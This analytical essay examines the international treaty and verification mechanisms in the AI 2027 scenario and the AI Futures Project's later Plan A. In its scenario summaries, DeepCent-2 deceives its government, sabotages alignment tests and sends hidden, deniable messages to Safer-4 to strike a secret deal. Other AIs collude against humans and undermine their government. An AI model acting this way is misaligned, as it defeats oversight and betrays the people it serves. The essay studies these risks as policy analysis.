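In Appendix S, Kokotajlo and colleagues list four ways for each country to check that the other is keeping its word.

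| Option | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hacking and satellites may reveal a large training run | The easiest to defeat, since a country could train an AI on a hidden server under tight security |
| Switching the chips off | The most reliable, since inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off | Extremely costly, and each side would assume that the other had kept a few hidden clusters |
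| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | The chips keep working while the other country monitors what they do | Owners may tamper with the devices, so each side must let the other help design, install and inspect them |
| AI-powered lie detection | Each side could simply ask the other's officials whether they are cheating | Today's lie detectors don't work well, and politicians don't want better ones |

Under the hardware option, each country would register its most advanced chips with the other. The AIs in the scenario plan to build on a proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), in which the AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), all parties could trust such a device only if it were fully open source, auditable and able to withstand tampering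 by governments. Early versions might have to compromise on security.

The AIs seem confident that a fairly aggressive version would work if both governments cooperated. But in December 2027, OpenBrain's staff know that their newest model, Safer-1, is misaligned, and DeepCent's model is misaligned too. A government would have good reason to discount advice from either model about which devices are safe to rely on.

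Lie detection can only show what a person believes, a further limit that the appendix doesn't mention. By the summer of 2028, China's leaders believe that their AI is loyal, so they would pass a test on that question even though they are wrong.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

Whichever option the two countries chose, each would assume that the other had some secret data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this need not ruin an agreement, because a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute would do research only about 5% as fast.

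They think this would be tolerable for a short time if all declared chips were off. Over a longer period, it would favour whichever country was better at smuggling chips and finding the other's smuggled chips. They worry less about hidden clusters under the hardware option, because the declared data centres would keep working. A small secret project couldn't compete with those data centres, even if they ran safer, less capable AIs at first.

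That estimate makes speed proportional to compute. With the exponent of 0.18 implied by the scenario's February 2028 figures, the hidden cluster's relative speed would be

0.05^0.18 ≈ 0.58,

or more than half the original speed. This is probably far too high, since the exponent also reflects differences in the quality of the two sides' AIs. But the true figure could still be well above 5%.

At 5% of OpenBrain's February multiplier of 200, a secret project could still move ten times as fast as human researchers while everyone else's chips were off. A moratorium might therefore give the two countries a few months, but it would be a poor basis for a lasting agreement unless inspectors kept hidden compute well below 5%.

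Equal percentages would also favour the United States. On the scenario's totals for August 2027, 5% of American compute is about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, while 5% of China's is about 400,000. The American 5% is more than OpenBrain owned in late 2025 and about a third of China's total compute.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), MIRI researcher Max Harms, writing for himself and not for the institute, expects both countries to cheat a lot, doing secret research while appearing to cooperate. The scenario also assumes some cheating. The disagreement is about how much it would matter, which depends mainly on how far a secret project could get with few chips.

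### DeepCent-2's secret offer

By June 2028, both countries have superintelligent AIs, Safer-4 in America and DeepCent-2 in China. At a new summit, some American delegates get advice from Safer-4 through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops.

Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The American diplomats say they can prove it if China hands over the model's weights, but the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centres, but the talks make no progress.

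In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling the Chinese government. It hides its message, perhaps as euphemisms in its public writing, so that it can deny having sent it. Humans have to rely on Safer-4 to tell them what the message means. DeepCent-2 admits that it is completely misaligned and does not care about China. It wants to gather power and compute and do research forever, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer for its cooperation.

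The two AIs divide up outer space. Safer-4 and its American partners are more powerful, so they get most of the resources, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't care much about Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost whatever it wants there. In exchange for a few extra percent of space, DeepCent-2 will help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

### The decoy treaty and Consensus-1

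The AIs don't trust each other, so they need a way to enforce their secret treaty. They write a second treaty for the public, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call a decoy. It gives both countries nearly everything they want, and its enforcement mechanism also enforces the secret treaty.

That mechanism is a new AI called Consensus-1, which Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design together. Its overriding goal is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. The two AIs will also design chips that can run nothing else. The scenario doesn't explain how, but a chip could refuse to load any model without the right cryptographic signature, much as a phone refuses unapproved software. (The August chapter is looser and has the chips run any "treaty-compliant" AI, which would explain how Safer-4's successors are still running in 2029.)

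DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything. The White House could try to warn China, and AI 2027 considers whether officials might prove their honesty with an AI lie detector. It concludes that China wouldn't trust an American detector and that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

Both governments accept the public treaty because the public wants a deal, the pace of change frightens people, and the AIs make a compelling case that the checks will work. Neither government was convinced of that in December. By July, they have been persuaded by AIs they can no longer evaluate, one of which is lying to its own government.

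Chip factories, known as fabs, begin converting to the new chips in August. Both countries upgrade their data centres in stages and aim to finish at about the same time, so that neither gains by backing out. They can replace the most important chips first, so that either country would lose a lot by defecting early on. The process should take several months, and by October the new chips are a "significant minority" of the total.

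The plan doesn't require finding every chip. Once a large majority of chips on both sides run AIs that abide by the treaty, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own AIs. These AIs would also search for hidden data centres. This could be a major advantage over an ordinary inspection regime, in which a government that wants to cheat can use its police and intelligence services to hide chips.

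### Breaking the treaty partway through

The most dangerous period is before the replacement is complete. In Appendix P, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that one country defects when 30% of the chips are new. The defector must then fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's. If each country started with 100 units of power, the defector would control 70 and face 130.

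The countries in the scenario are unequal. The table shows what each would control and what it would face if it defected, assuming that power is proportional to chips and that America starts with five units to China's one, as OpenBrain did after the consolidation.

| Share of chips replaced | If America defects | If China defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 against 1.0 | 1.0 against 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.5 against 1.5 | 0.9 against 5.1 |
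| 30% | 3.5 against 2.5 | 0.7 against 5.3 |
| 40% | 3.0 against 3.0 | 0.6 against 5.4 |
| 60% | 2.0 against 4.0 | 0.4 against 5.6 |

At the 30% mark, America would still be the stronger side if it defected. A country that starts with r times its rival's power loses its majority once the share of chips replaced reaches (r − 1)/2r, which is 40% when r is 5. Until then, China has to rely on American good faith, while America is safe from China throughout. The treaty begins to restrain America well before 40%, because America's advantage falls from 5:1 to 1.4:1 by the 30% mark. Replacing the most important chips first would reduce that advantage faster.

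These numbers depend on the new AIs being able to fight back. A government that controls the buildings might cut the power to the new chips before announcing its exit from the treaty. America would then have 3.5 units to China's 1 when 30% of the chips were new, and it would stay ahead until 80% were new. For the deterrent to work, Consensus-1 would need to control weapons, robots or power stations as well as chips. Both governments would therefore have to hand over much of their military power early, while they could still change their minds.

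Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a similar assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario implicitly assumes the leading AI quickly gains godlike economic and destructive powers. In the race ending, that AI is Agent-5 and then Consensus-1. A less powerful enforcer might fail to find a hidden data centre or stop a determined army.

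The scenario also doesn't mention limiting AI research while the chips are being replaced. With a progress multiplier of 200, four months would bring more than 60 years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace, ignoring diminishing returns. One side might get so far ahead that the other's chips no longer mattered. The treaty would need to restrict research from the day it was signed, using one of the cruder checks in Appendix S.

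### The same deal in the race ending

The race ending contains almost the same treaty. In that ending, OpenBrain never shuts down Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other against humans, and each convinces its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029, after an arms build-up, the two AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, also called Consensus-1.

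| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | July 2028 | 2029 |
| American AI | Safer-4, aligned | Agent-5, misaligned |
| Chinese AI | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2 or a successor, misaligned |
| What the public hears | A lasting peace treaty | An end to the arms race, with AI for everyone's benefit |
| What Consensus-1 enforces | A division of space between America and DeepCent-2 | A compromise between two misaligned AIs |
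| Who knows the real terms | The AIs and the White House | Only the AIs |
| Result | Humans keep control, and China's government falls in 2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 |

In the race ending, international monitors watch America replace its chips, and China goes through a similar procedure. As far as the scenario shows, both countries do what they promised. In either ending, an inspector would see old chips leaving and new chips arriving and running Consensus-1. Inspectors can establish which AI is running, but not whether its goals are good.

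The goals of the AIs that design the mechanism determine what it enforces. In Appendix P, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a jointly designed enforcer is impossible today but will be easy once people know how to align superintelligence. If developers can align an AI to a document describing its goals, they can align it to a treaty. So the treaty can't replace alignment research, because it works for humans only if that research has already succeeded.

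The White House can't be sure it is in the ending where its AI is aligned. OpenBrain's safety team has doubts about Safer-4 in April 2028 because AIs wrote most of its safety case and tests. Safer-4 reports the secret deal honestly in July, but a misaligned AI could have told an equally convincing story in which America got most of the universe.

### Who could check the new chips

Humans would need a way to confirm that the new chips do what the treaty requires. Aarne and Petrie discuss how rival countries could come to trust a chip, and many of their methods would help against ordinary cheating in a factory. Inspectors from both sides would watch production, different parties would make and test the chips, and customers would receive random batches.

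Inspectors would also take a random sample and image the chips in detail to see whether they match the approved design. If they sampled one chip in 1,000 and a cheat had slipped in 1,000 bad ones, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With 100 bad chips, it would be only about 10%. That might be acceptable, since a hundred chips wouldn't support much secret research. But Aarne and Petrie warn that someone might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

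Checking chips against the approved design won't reveal a flaw in the design itself. Such flaws can be subtle. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Their main remedy is for rivals to design the chip together and justify every choice to each other, so that a choice with a hidden purpose stands out. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own security processor for the device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Countries outside both blocs could also trust that device, as long as the blocs weren't colluding.

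In *AI 2027*, the two AIs that design the chips, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2, are colluding. They can follow each other's reasoning, but the human engineers probably can't. Like a third country, the engineers have to hope the two sides haven't made a private deal. Having rival designers therefore does little to protect people from the two AIs, though it does protect each AI from the other.

A simpler approach would be to keep the checking device separate from the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that when the same chip both runs an AI and checks it, improving security may mean delaying or replacing the entire chip. The "Interlock" design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is meant to verify how an AI chip is used without requiring trust in the chip's internal workings. Human engineers could build such a device and keep it simple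 enough to understand. It would give them independent evidence of what the chips were running, although it couldn't show whether Consensus-1 was on their side.

### Whether the weaker AI could trust the stronger one

DeepCent-2 may face a milder version of the same problem. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* argues that in the race ending, if Agent-5 is much more capable than the Chinese AI, the Chinese AI can't tell whether Agent-5 is cheating when they build their successor. The Chinese AI would want a larger share to make up for that risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give. The objection also applies to the slowdown ending if Safer-4 is far enough ahead of DeepCent-2. OpenBrain's lead was modest in February, but it was growing.

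Gatlen also doubts that two AIs could combine their values in one successor, because a model's values are spread throughout its network. His personal guess is that there is about a 90% chance Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. This objection is stronger against the race ending, where Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs, than against the slowdown ending, where it only has to enforce a treaty whose terms the AIs can write down.

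If a joint successor proved too difficult, Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. For example, if open conflict gave Agent-5 a 40% chance of winning and the Chinese AI a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both were destroyed, a lottery with odds of 80% and 20% would double each AI's chances. But someone would still have to enforce the result by making sure the loser was deleted.

In his MIRI essay, Harms criticises much of the slowdown ending but accepts this part. He agrees that superintelligences could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly, and he thinks a treaty could come in 2028 even in the race ending. The two critics mostly disagree about how well AIs could understand and shape other AIs, and there is no direct evidence on that for systems this capable.

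### Whether fabs could convert in months

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the scenario's industrial build-up to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligences could manage a conversion about five times as fast. But fabs are much harder to run than car factories.

Readers raised this in a question-and-answer session with the authors on Astral Codex Ten. One argued that chipmaking depends on unwritten knowledge and thousands of settings that engineers find by trial and error. He said about 50% of Samsung's chips are usable from processes where TSMC gets over 80%, and that greater intelligence wouldn't help much because the work takes time and experiments. Another found it odd that robots and weapons advance so quickly in the scenario while chipmaking stays slow. The first reader then gave the best case he could for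 the other side, in which AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann direct robots that run experiments day and night. He thought this might produce impressive results but doubted it would happen by 2028.

The treaty may require less than these objections imply. Adding a security feature to a chip doesn't require a more advanced manufacturing process, so existing production lines might be able to make the new chips. Making enough of them is a separate constraint. The second reader noted that the project forecasts the world's compute growing by a factor of 2.25 each year. If every new chip complied with the treaty from the first day, and each replaced an old chip of equal computing power, the new chips' share of the world's compute after t years would be 2.25^t − 1. That gives about 15% after two months, 50% after six and 100% after ten.

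On that calculation, a "significant minority" by October is possible, and "several months" for the whole replacement is optimistic but not absurd. The start is harder to believe, because an advanced chip usually spends around three months in the fab. Chips that reach data centres in October would have had to enter production in July, when the AIs had only just made their deal. The scenario also doesn't say who makes China's new chips. Chinese fabs are well behind TSMC's, and TSMC could supply China only if America relaxed its export controls.

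The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also uses Consensus-1, but its AIs estimate that making enough treaty-compliant chips will take nearly a year, longer than in *AI 2027*. The deal comes in December 2027, before AI-run factories have spread, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other.

As a stopgap, the governments in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI on them. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips and hope to keep them below 5% of the total. These measures fill the gap in the original treaty, but they cause severe economic damage that the original doesn't impose, and some people fear that the economy will collapse.

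### What Beijing actually signs

China's leaders think they have signed a peace treaty between equals. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The superintelligences on both sides had been planning this for years. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

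The treaty prevents a war, but it isn't a compromise between rival governments, because only Washington knows the real terms. Beijing agrees to something that will help destroy the Chinese government, and it would almost certainly have refused if it had understood the deal. Real Chinese leaders can also read *AI 2027*, which gives them a reason to reject any treaty that their AI helped to design.

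MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in stopping progress towards superintelligence, with each gathering its own evidence that the other is complying. Neither would have to believe an AI's account of the treaty, and they would make the agreement before there are superintelligences that could deceive them. The drawback is that both governments would have to be convinced of the danger early, when the evidence for it is weaker.

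In the MIRI essay, Harms says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He expects leaders to ask for better oversight of their AIs rather than a different kind of AI. This criticism applies less to the July treaty than to the rest of the ending, because Beijing signs without ever accepting that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. But Harms also expects any country that rolls back its AI to fall behind, and he thinks some developers would take their models elsewhere if both countries paused. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

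Kokotajlo has conceded some of the criticism. Commenting on the later scenario for the AI Futures Project, he wrote that a grand treaty after a few months of upheaval felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still takes the idea seriously because similar treaties often come up in the group's tabletop exercises. That is some evidence that people playing the two governments find such a deal attractive, but they don't have to hand over real weapons or chips. He also admitted a flaw earlier in the slowdown ending, where Agent-4 lets humans shut it down without a fight.

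In the later scenario, world leaders trust Consensus-1, and it eventually betrays many of them. According to the scenario's main author, they accept it because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs can easily trick them, and because they see few alternatives to war. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He wrote that he didn't know whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

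## What Plan A asks of the two governments

In the slowdown ending, the two governments get a treaty only after superintelligent AIs write it for them. The AI Futures Project recommends making a deal years earlier, while people can still check what they are signing, and starting to build the tools for it now.

### Early requests to Washington

Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, was the first part of that advice. Marsh wasn't speaking for the group, although most of its staff tentatively agreed with him. He asked Congress for a small joint committee on artificial general intelligence with the power to subpoena company leaders. He also made two requests about compute, each meant to address a suspicion that could ruin a deal with China.

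Each country may suspect the other of hiding chips. Marsh proposed a registry listing the location and owner of every AI chip above some level of performance. Intelligence agencies could begin compiling it without China's cooperation, because large data centres are easy to spot and give off a lot of heat. For chips inside the United States, he suggested using the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act. The US could later compare its registry with a Chinese one.

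Either country might also suspect the other of training forbidden models on its declared chips. Marsh wanted the US government to fund a kit that makes a data centre "inference-only", so that its chips can run models from an approved list but can't train new ones. Without it, inspectors might have to unplug the chips to be sure no one was training on them, and AI companies would lobby hard against losing their main source of revenue. The government would try the kit on small data centres, require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion, and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

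Under his suggested first deal, the two countries would tell each other about their AI progress and check each other's large data centres, but neither would have to limit anything. He argued against waiting, because China is building its own chip supply chain and inspectors would have more chips to find each year.

Marsh was much warier of measures that would help America win a race, such as a law explicitly letting the federal government consolidate compute. That law would remove some of the legal risk that the President runs in *AI 2027*. It would also leave America better off if talks failed, which might persuade China to negotiate but might also make the US government prefer racing to negotiating. Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about export controls too. The controls deny chips to China, but they also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are harder to count.

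### The five plans

Marsh sorted the possible strategies into Plans A to D. *AI 2040* adds Plan S, for shutdown.

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to develop AI slowly, and each verifies that the other is complying |
| B | The US government builds a lead of a year or more, partly by sabotaging Chinese projects, and spends it on alignment research |
| C | A company that worries about alignment gathers as much compute as it can, gets ahead, and then slows down |
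| D | Companies race to superintelligence with little government oversight |
| S | Governments ban compute-intensive AI research, so nobody trains new frontier models |

Marsh thinks Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AIs or a few people, compared with Plan B. He considers Plans C and D worse than Plan B. He also thought Plan A was the least likely of the four to happen.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* mixes two of these plans. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, matches the scenario to Plan C, and OpenBrain does slow down for safety. But the President also gives OpenBrain other companies' chips and approves cyberattacks on DeepCent, as in Plan B. In *AI 2040*, by Zvi's account, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the government carries out one of the plans in 2029.

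### Terms and timetable

Under Plan A, the US and China make a deal in 2029. They declare their chips, move them to data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect, and jointly control where new chips go. Large-scale AI research then stops for about six months, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train more capable models from the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. Other countries can join as observers, which follow the rules in exchange for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling, once it reaches roughly the level of top human geniuses.

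The limits on compute are looser. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, quotes the scenario's growth rates as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040.

| Period | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No large-scale AI research for about six months | Frozen |
| 2030–2033 | Grows about fivefold each year | Rises under a shared ceiling |
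| 2034–2040 | Grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year | Pauses at top-human level from the mid-2030s |
| About 2040 | – | Superintelligence |

With four years at the faster rate and six at the middle of the slower range, the world's compute grows by a factor of

10^(4 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.2) = 10^4,

or ten thousand. *AI 2027* has compute growing by a factor of 2.25 each year, so Plan A builds chips more than twice as fast in its early years as the scenario about a race. It slows AI down by limiting algorithms. Companies may look for better ones, but they have to publish them, and a joint body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

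One author explained this choice in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. If progress comes mostly from chips, governments can reverse it by switching off or destroying the chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm. Davidson, who disagrees with the choice, accepts that it has another advantage. Companies with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas companies short of compute would be tempted to use smaller models that reason in neuralese.

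The pause at top-human level gives researchers several years to use these AIs for alignment research. According to Astral Codex Ten, today's alignment methods might still mostly work at that level, and if they don't, guards, monitoring and other AIs can keep a misaligned model inside its data centre. Once researchers are very confident in the AIs' alignment, governments hand them what the post calls the "sovereignty layer". For example, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders kept making policy. The date of 2040 is partly for the sake of the story. If the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, people should wait.

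The agreement has no set procedure for deciding when to raise the ceiling. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan therefore called it only half of a deal. An author replied, in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought that even letting countries improvise case by case would be a large improvement, as long as they could see each other's research. That may be true in the first year, but by the mid-2030s each increase could be worth trillions of dollars, and two governments with no agreed way to settle disputes would argue about every one.

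### Publishing the research

Ajeya Cotra's essay *Total research transparency would be nice* calls publication the "beating heart" of Plan A, because the two countries would use the published research to work out what to regulate. The transparency supplement compares publication with three alternatives and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

| Option | Who sees the research | Share leaked |
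|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on a secure site; the public may get redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | 14% |
| Shutdown (Plan S) | Nobody, since there is no new large-scale research | – |

Even total transparency doesn't make all AI progress public, because some of it consists of large datasets that companies don't have to publish. The model weights also stay secret. Research happens in special data centres, where anyone can buy compute and study the newest models on the same terms as company staff. Outsiders can request code, experimental results and the AIs' written reasoning. Anything that leaves the data centres also goes into a public database, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data protects the weights.

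The limit of one megabyte a second still allows 86 gigabytes a day, so a thief who captured the whole channel could remove a one-terabyte model in 12 days. Theft over the network would take decades, as Astral Codex Ten expects, only if the model were 600 terabytes or more, or if the thief had only a small share of the channel. The public copy of everything that leaves probably gives better protection, because anyone could inspect it and a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

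The AI Futures Project supports publication mainly because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Today, an official who wants to know whether a new model is safe has to ask the company that built it. With publication, academics and rival companies could check the company's safety case (its documented argument that the model is safe), and a court could judge whether a regulator was being fair. Companies and governments would also find it much harder to train hidden loyalties into an AI if outsiders could follow every step of the training.

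Publication should also weaken the incentive to race. A company might develop neuralese today because it fears a competitor will do so first. In Plan A, it would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would have to share the results of its own. But this effect may be small. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion reported that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, was asked on a podcast whether researchers might work harder if they could publish, as academics do. Dean reportedly found the argument compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

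The supplement lists two drawbacks to its proposal. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. The leading companies and much of the US executive branch would also probably oppose the proposal.

### What changed from the slowdown ending

| | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | July 2028, after superintelligence | 2029, about a year before superintelligence would have arrived |
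| Who designs it | Two AIs, one of which is deceiving its government | The governments |
| Developers at the frontier | One American project and one Chinese | Dozens of companies around the world |
| Research | Secret | Public, apart from weights and some data |
| Largest holder of compute | OpenBrain, with 50% of the world's total | The US as a whole, with 35% by 2040 |

Most of these reversals depend on the early deal. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs its rivals' chips and can't publish anything because it is racing DeepCent. If China has also agreed to slow down, America no longer needs to stay so far ahead. But a president who adopted the rest of Plan A without a deal would be giving America's best algorithms to an opponent that was still racing.

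The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for no longer relying on a single leader. First, it doesn't expect the winner of a race to be far ahead or to slow down voluntarily. Second, even if the winner's AIs were aligned, a few people would control "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. The slowdown ending relies on luck at that point. In Plan A, many companies have similar AIs, so a government that used one to spread propaganda would have to compete with foreign AIs that told its citizens the truth.

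Davidson points out that if AI is spread out, every company that catches up is another that could start an uncontrolled race to superintelligence if the deal collapsed. Washington would also have to give up much of its lead in compute. By his figures from the scenario, the American share of world compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The American advantage over China shrinks from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

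Marsh had already explained that governments shouldn't leave the deal until later because, after years of racing, there would be more chips to find, the stakes would be higher, and leaders would have less reliable information. A deal in 2029 would also mean that China's leaders wouldn't have to rely on a superintelligence that lies to them. But both governments would have to act on weaker evidence, as they would under MIRI's proposed treaty.

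Plan A and *AI 2027* both end with AIs enforcing the peace. The AI that guards the missiles in Plan A has much the same job as Consensus-1, the treaty enforcer in *AI 2027*. In Plan A, though, people get about a decade to study AIs before trusting one with that job, and outsiders can inspect how developers trained it.

### Would open research help a cheat?

The transparency supplement accepts that publishing algorithms would speed up secret projects, but argues that the alternatives wouldn't stop this either. Researchers can memorise an algorithm and carry it home, so even filtered transparency leaks an estimated 47% of new progress. By these very rough figures, publication gives a secret project about 1.4 times as much of that progress as filtering would. To cut the leak to 14%, the two governments would have to lock researchers and auditors inside the data centres and trust them completely,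 because almost no information could come out.

A commenter on the announcement wanted something closer to the rules for nuclear secrets, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. This would be meant to slow the whole field, and Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories to make sure it did. Another participant objected that the US and Chinese governments are the parties best able to run a large secret project, and both would have officials present when someone made a breakthrough. Secrecy would therefore keep the breakthrough from everyone except the parties most likely to cheat.

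Secrecy would still be useful against smaller groups if someone discovered an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone replied that such sudden leaps, far below the frontier's level of compute, have been rare. The writer would worry more if there were a reason to expect much more effort to go into finding them under Plan A. There is such a reason, because by the mid-2030s the scenario has billions of AIs at the level of human geniuses working on alignment, and the authors concede that this work will produce some better algorithms as a side effect. Regulators can watch those AIs, but past rates of discovery by human researchers aren't much of a guide to what the AIs would find.

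Davidson adds that a published but forbidden algorithm is a temptation, since a country that left the deal could use every banned technique at once. A government that started with filtering could publish more later, but it couldn't take back what it had already published.

### Is ten years too long or too short?

Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Some critics have argued that this is too long, and others that it is too short.

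In comments that Zvi reproduces, Maxwell Tabarrok says he thinks the case for pausing has lost its credibility, because alignment has improved along with capability and a pause in 2023 wouldn't have helped anyone make today's models safe. Larsen answered that Plan A doesn't pause now, but scales AI quickly to the level of top human experts and only then stops. Plan A also forecasts enormous growth during the slowdown. In its scenario, each American receives a yearly dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for deflation. Zvi finds the growth forecasts too optimistic but doesn't think the plan needs them. He also says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because its sacrifices would achieve very little.

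Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He sees Plan A mainly as a way to produce evidence that might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. Other critics want to wait several decades before anyone tries to build superintelligence, partly so that genetic engineering can raise human intelligence first. One of the scenario's authors replied that a large rise in intelligence across the whole population would take at least about 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and that smarter people might race faster.

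Plan A argues against a much longer delay because the deal probably wouldn't last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Iran nuclear agreement survived barely two years, while the START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades. Plan A needs eleven years, which is well within that range. But the START treaties limited weapons that neither side wanted to use, whereas both sides could profit every day from what Plan A limits. The post also predicts that hidden chips and cheaper hardware will become more dangerous over time.

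Davidson's objection is that Plan A makes a collapse worse the later it comes. He uses the project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times as fast. Compute has grown a hundredfold by 2033, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it has grown ten thousandfold, and the explosion takes

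365 days / 5^4 ≈ 0.6 days,

or 14 hours. The uncertainty in the growth rates for 2034 to 2040 widens this to between 5 hours and a day and a half. Nobody has tested the fivefold rule at anything like this scale, but even a much weaker effect would leave governments very little time to react.

How much this matters depends on the danger without Plan A. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a new danger. To guard against this, Plan A has each country threaten to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats.

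### Shutting down or dismantling the chip supply chain

Plan S would avoid the build-up of chips. It resembles MIRI's proposed agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research but leave people free to use today's AI. Inspectors would only need to count chips and visit data centres, not look at anyone's algorithms. The AI Futures Project's main worry is that a shutdown would eventually break down and the race would start again from the same place, with the same chips.

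A participant in the discussion of the announcement proposed getting around this by dismantling the supply chain as well. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the fabs, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines, and would disperse the engineers. He thought that if the deal later collapsed, rebuilding everything would take 10 to 20 years, and diplomats could use that time to negotiate another one.

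He also thought governments would be better at this than at regulating algorithms, because fabs are physical objects that governments know how to control. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that seems to make its model slightly smarter. The American regulator, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, takes months to raise the matter, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the technique. He doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

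One of the scenario's authors said this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main concern was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A but might matter a great deal in a world with almost no others. If each were an H100 running at 40% of its speed, then over five years, about as long as the proposer expects chips to last, the project could perform

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^27 operations.

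That is less than the 10^28 that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain for a single model after late 2025. The author imagined the project improving its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 by 2040, which would make its compute equivalent to 6 to 60 of those training runs. So the danger is real, but it develops slowly and depends on the project staying secret for years. The proposer thought spies would be more than 70% likely to find it. He added that even a secret superintelligence would have to build its robots and factories from nothing, while one in Plan A could try to seize an enormous existing robot economy.

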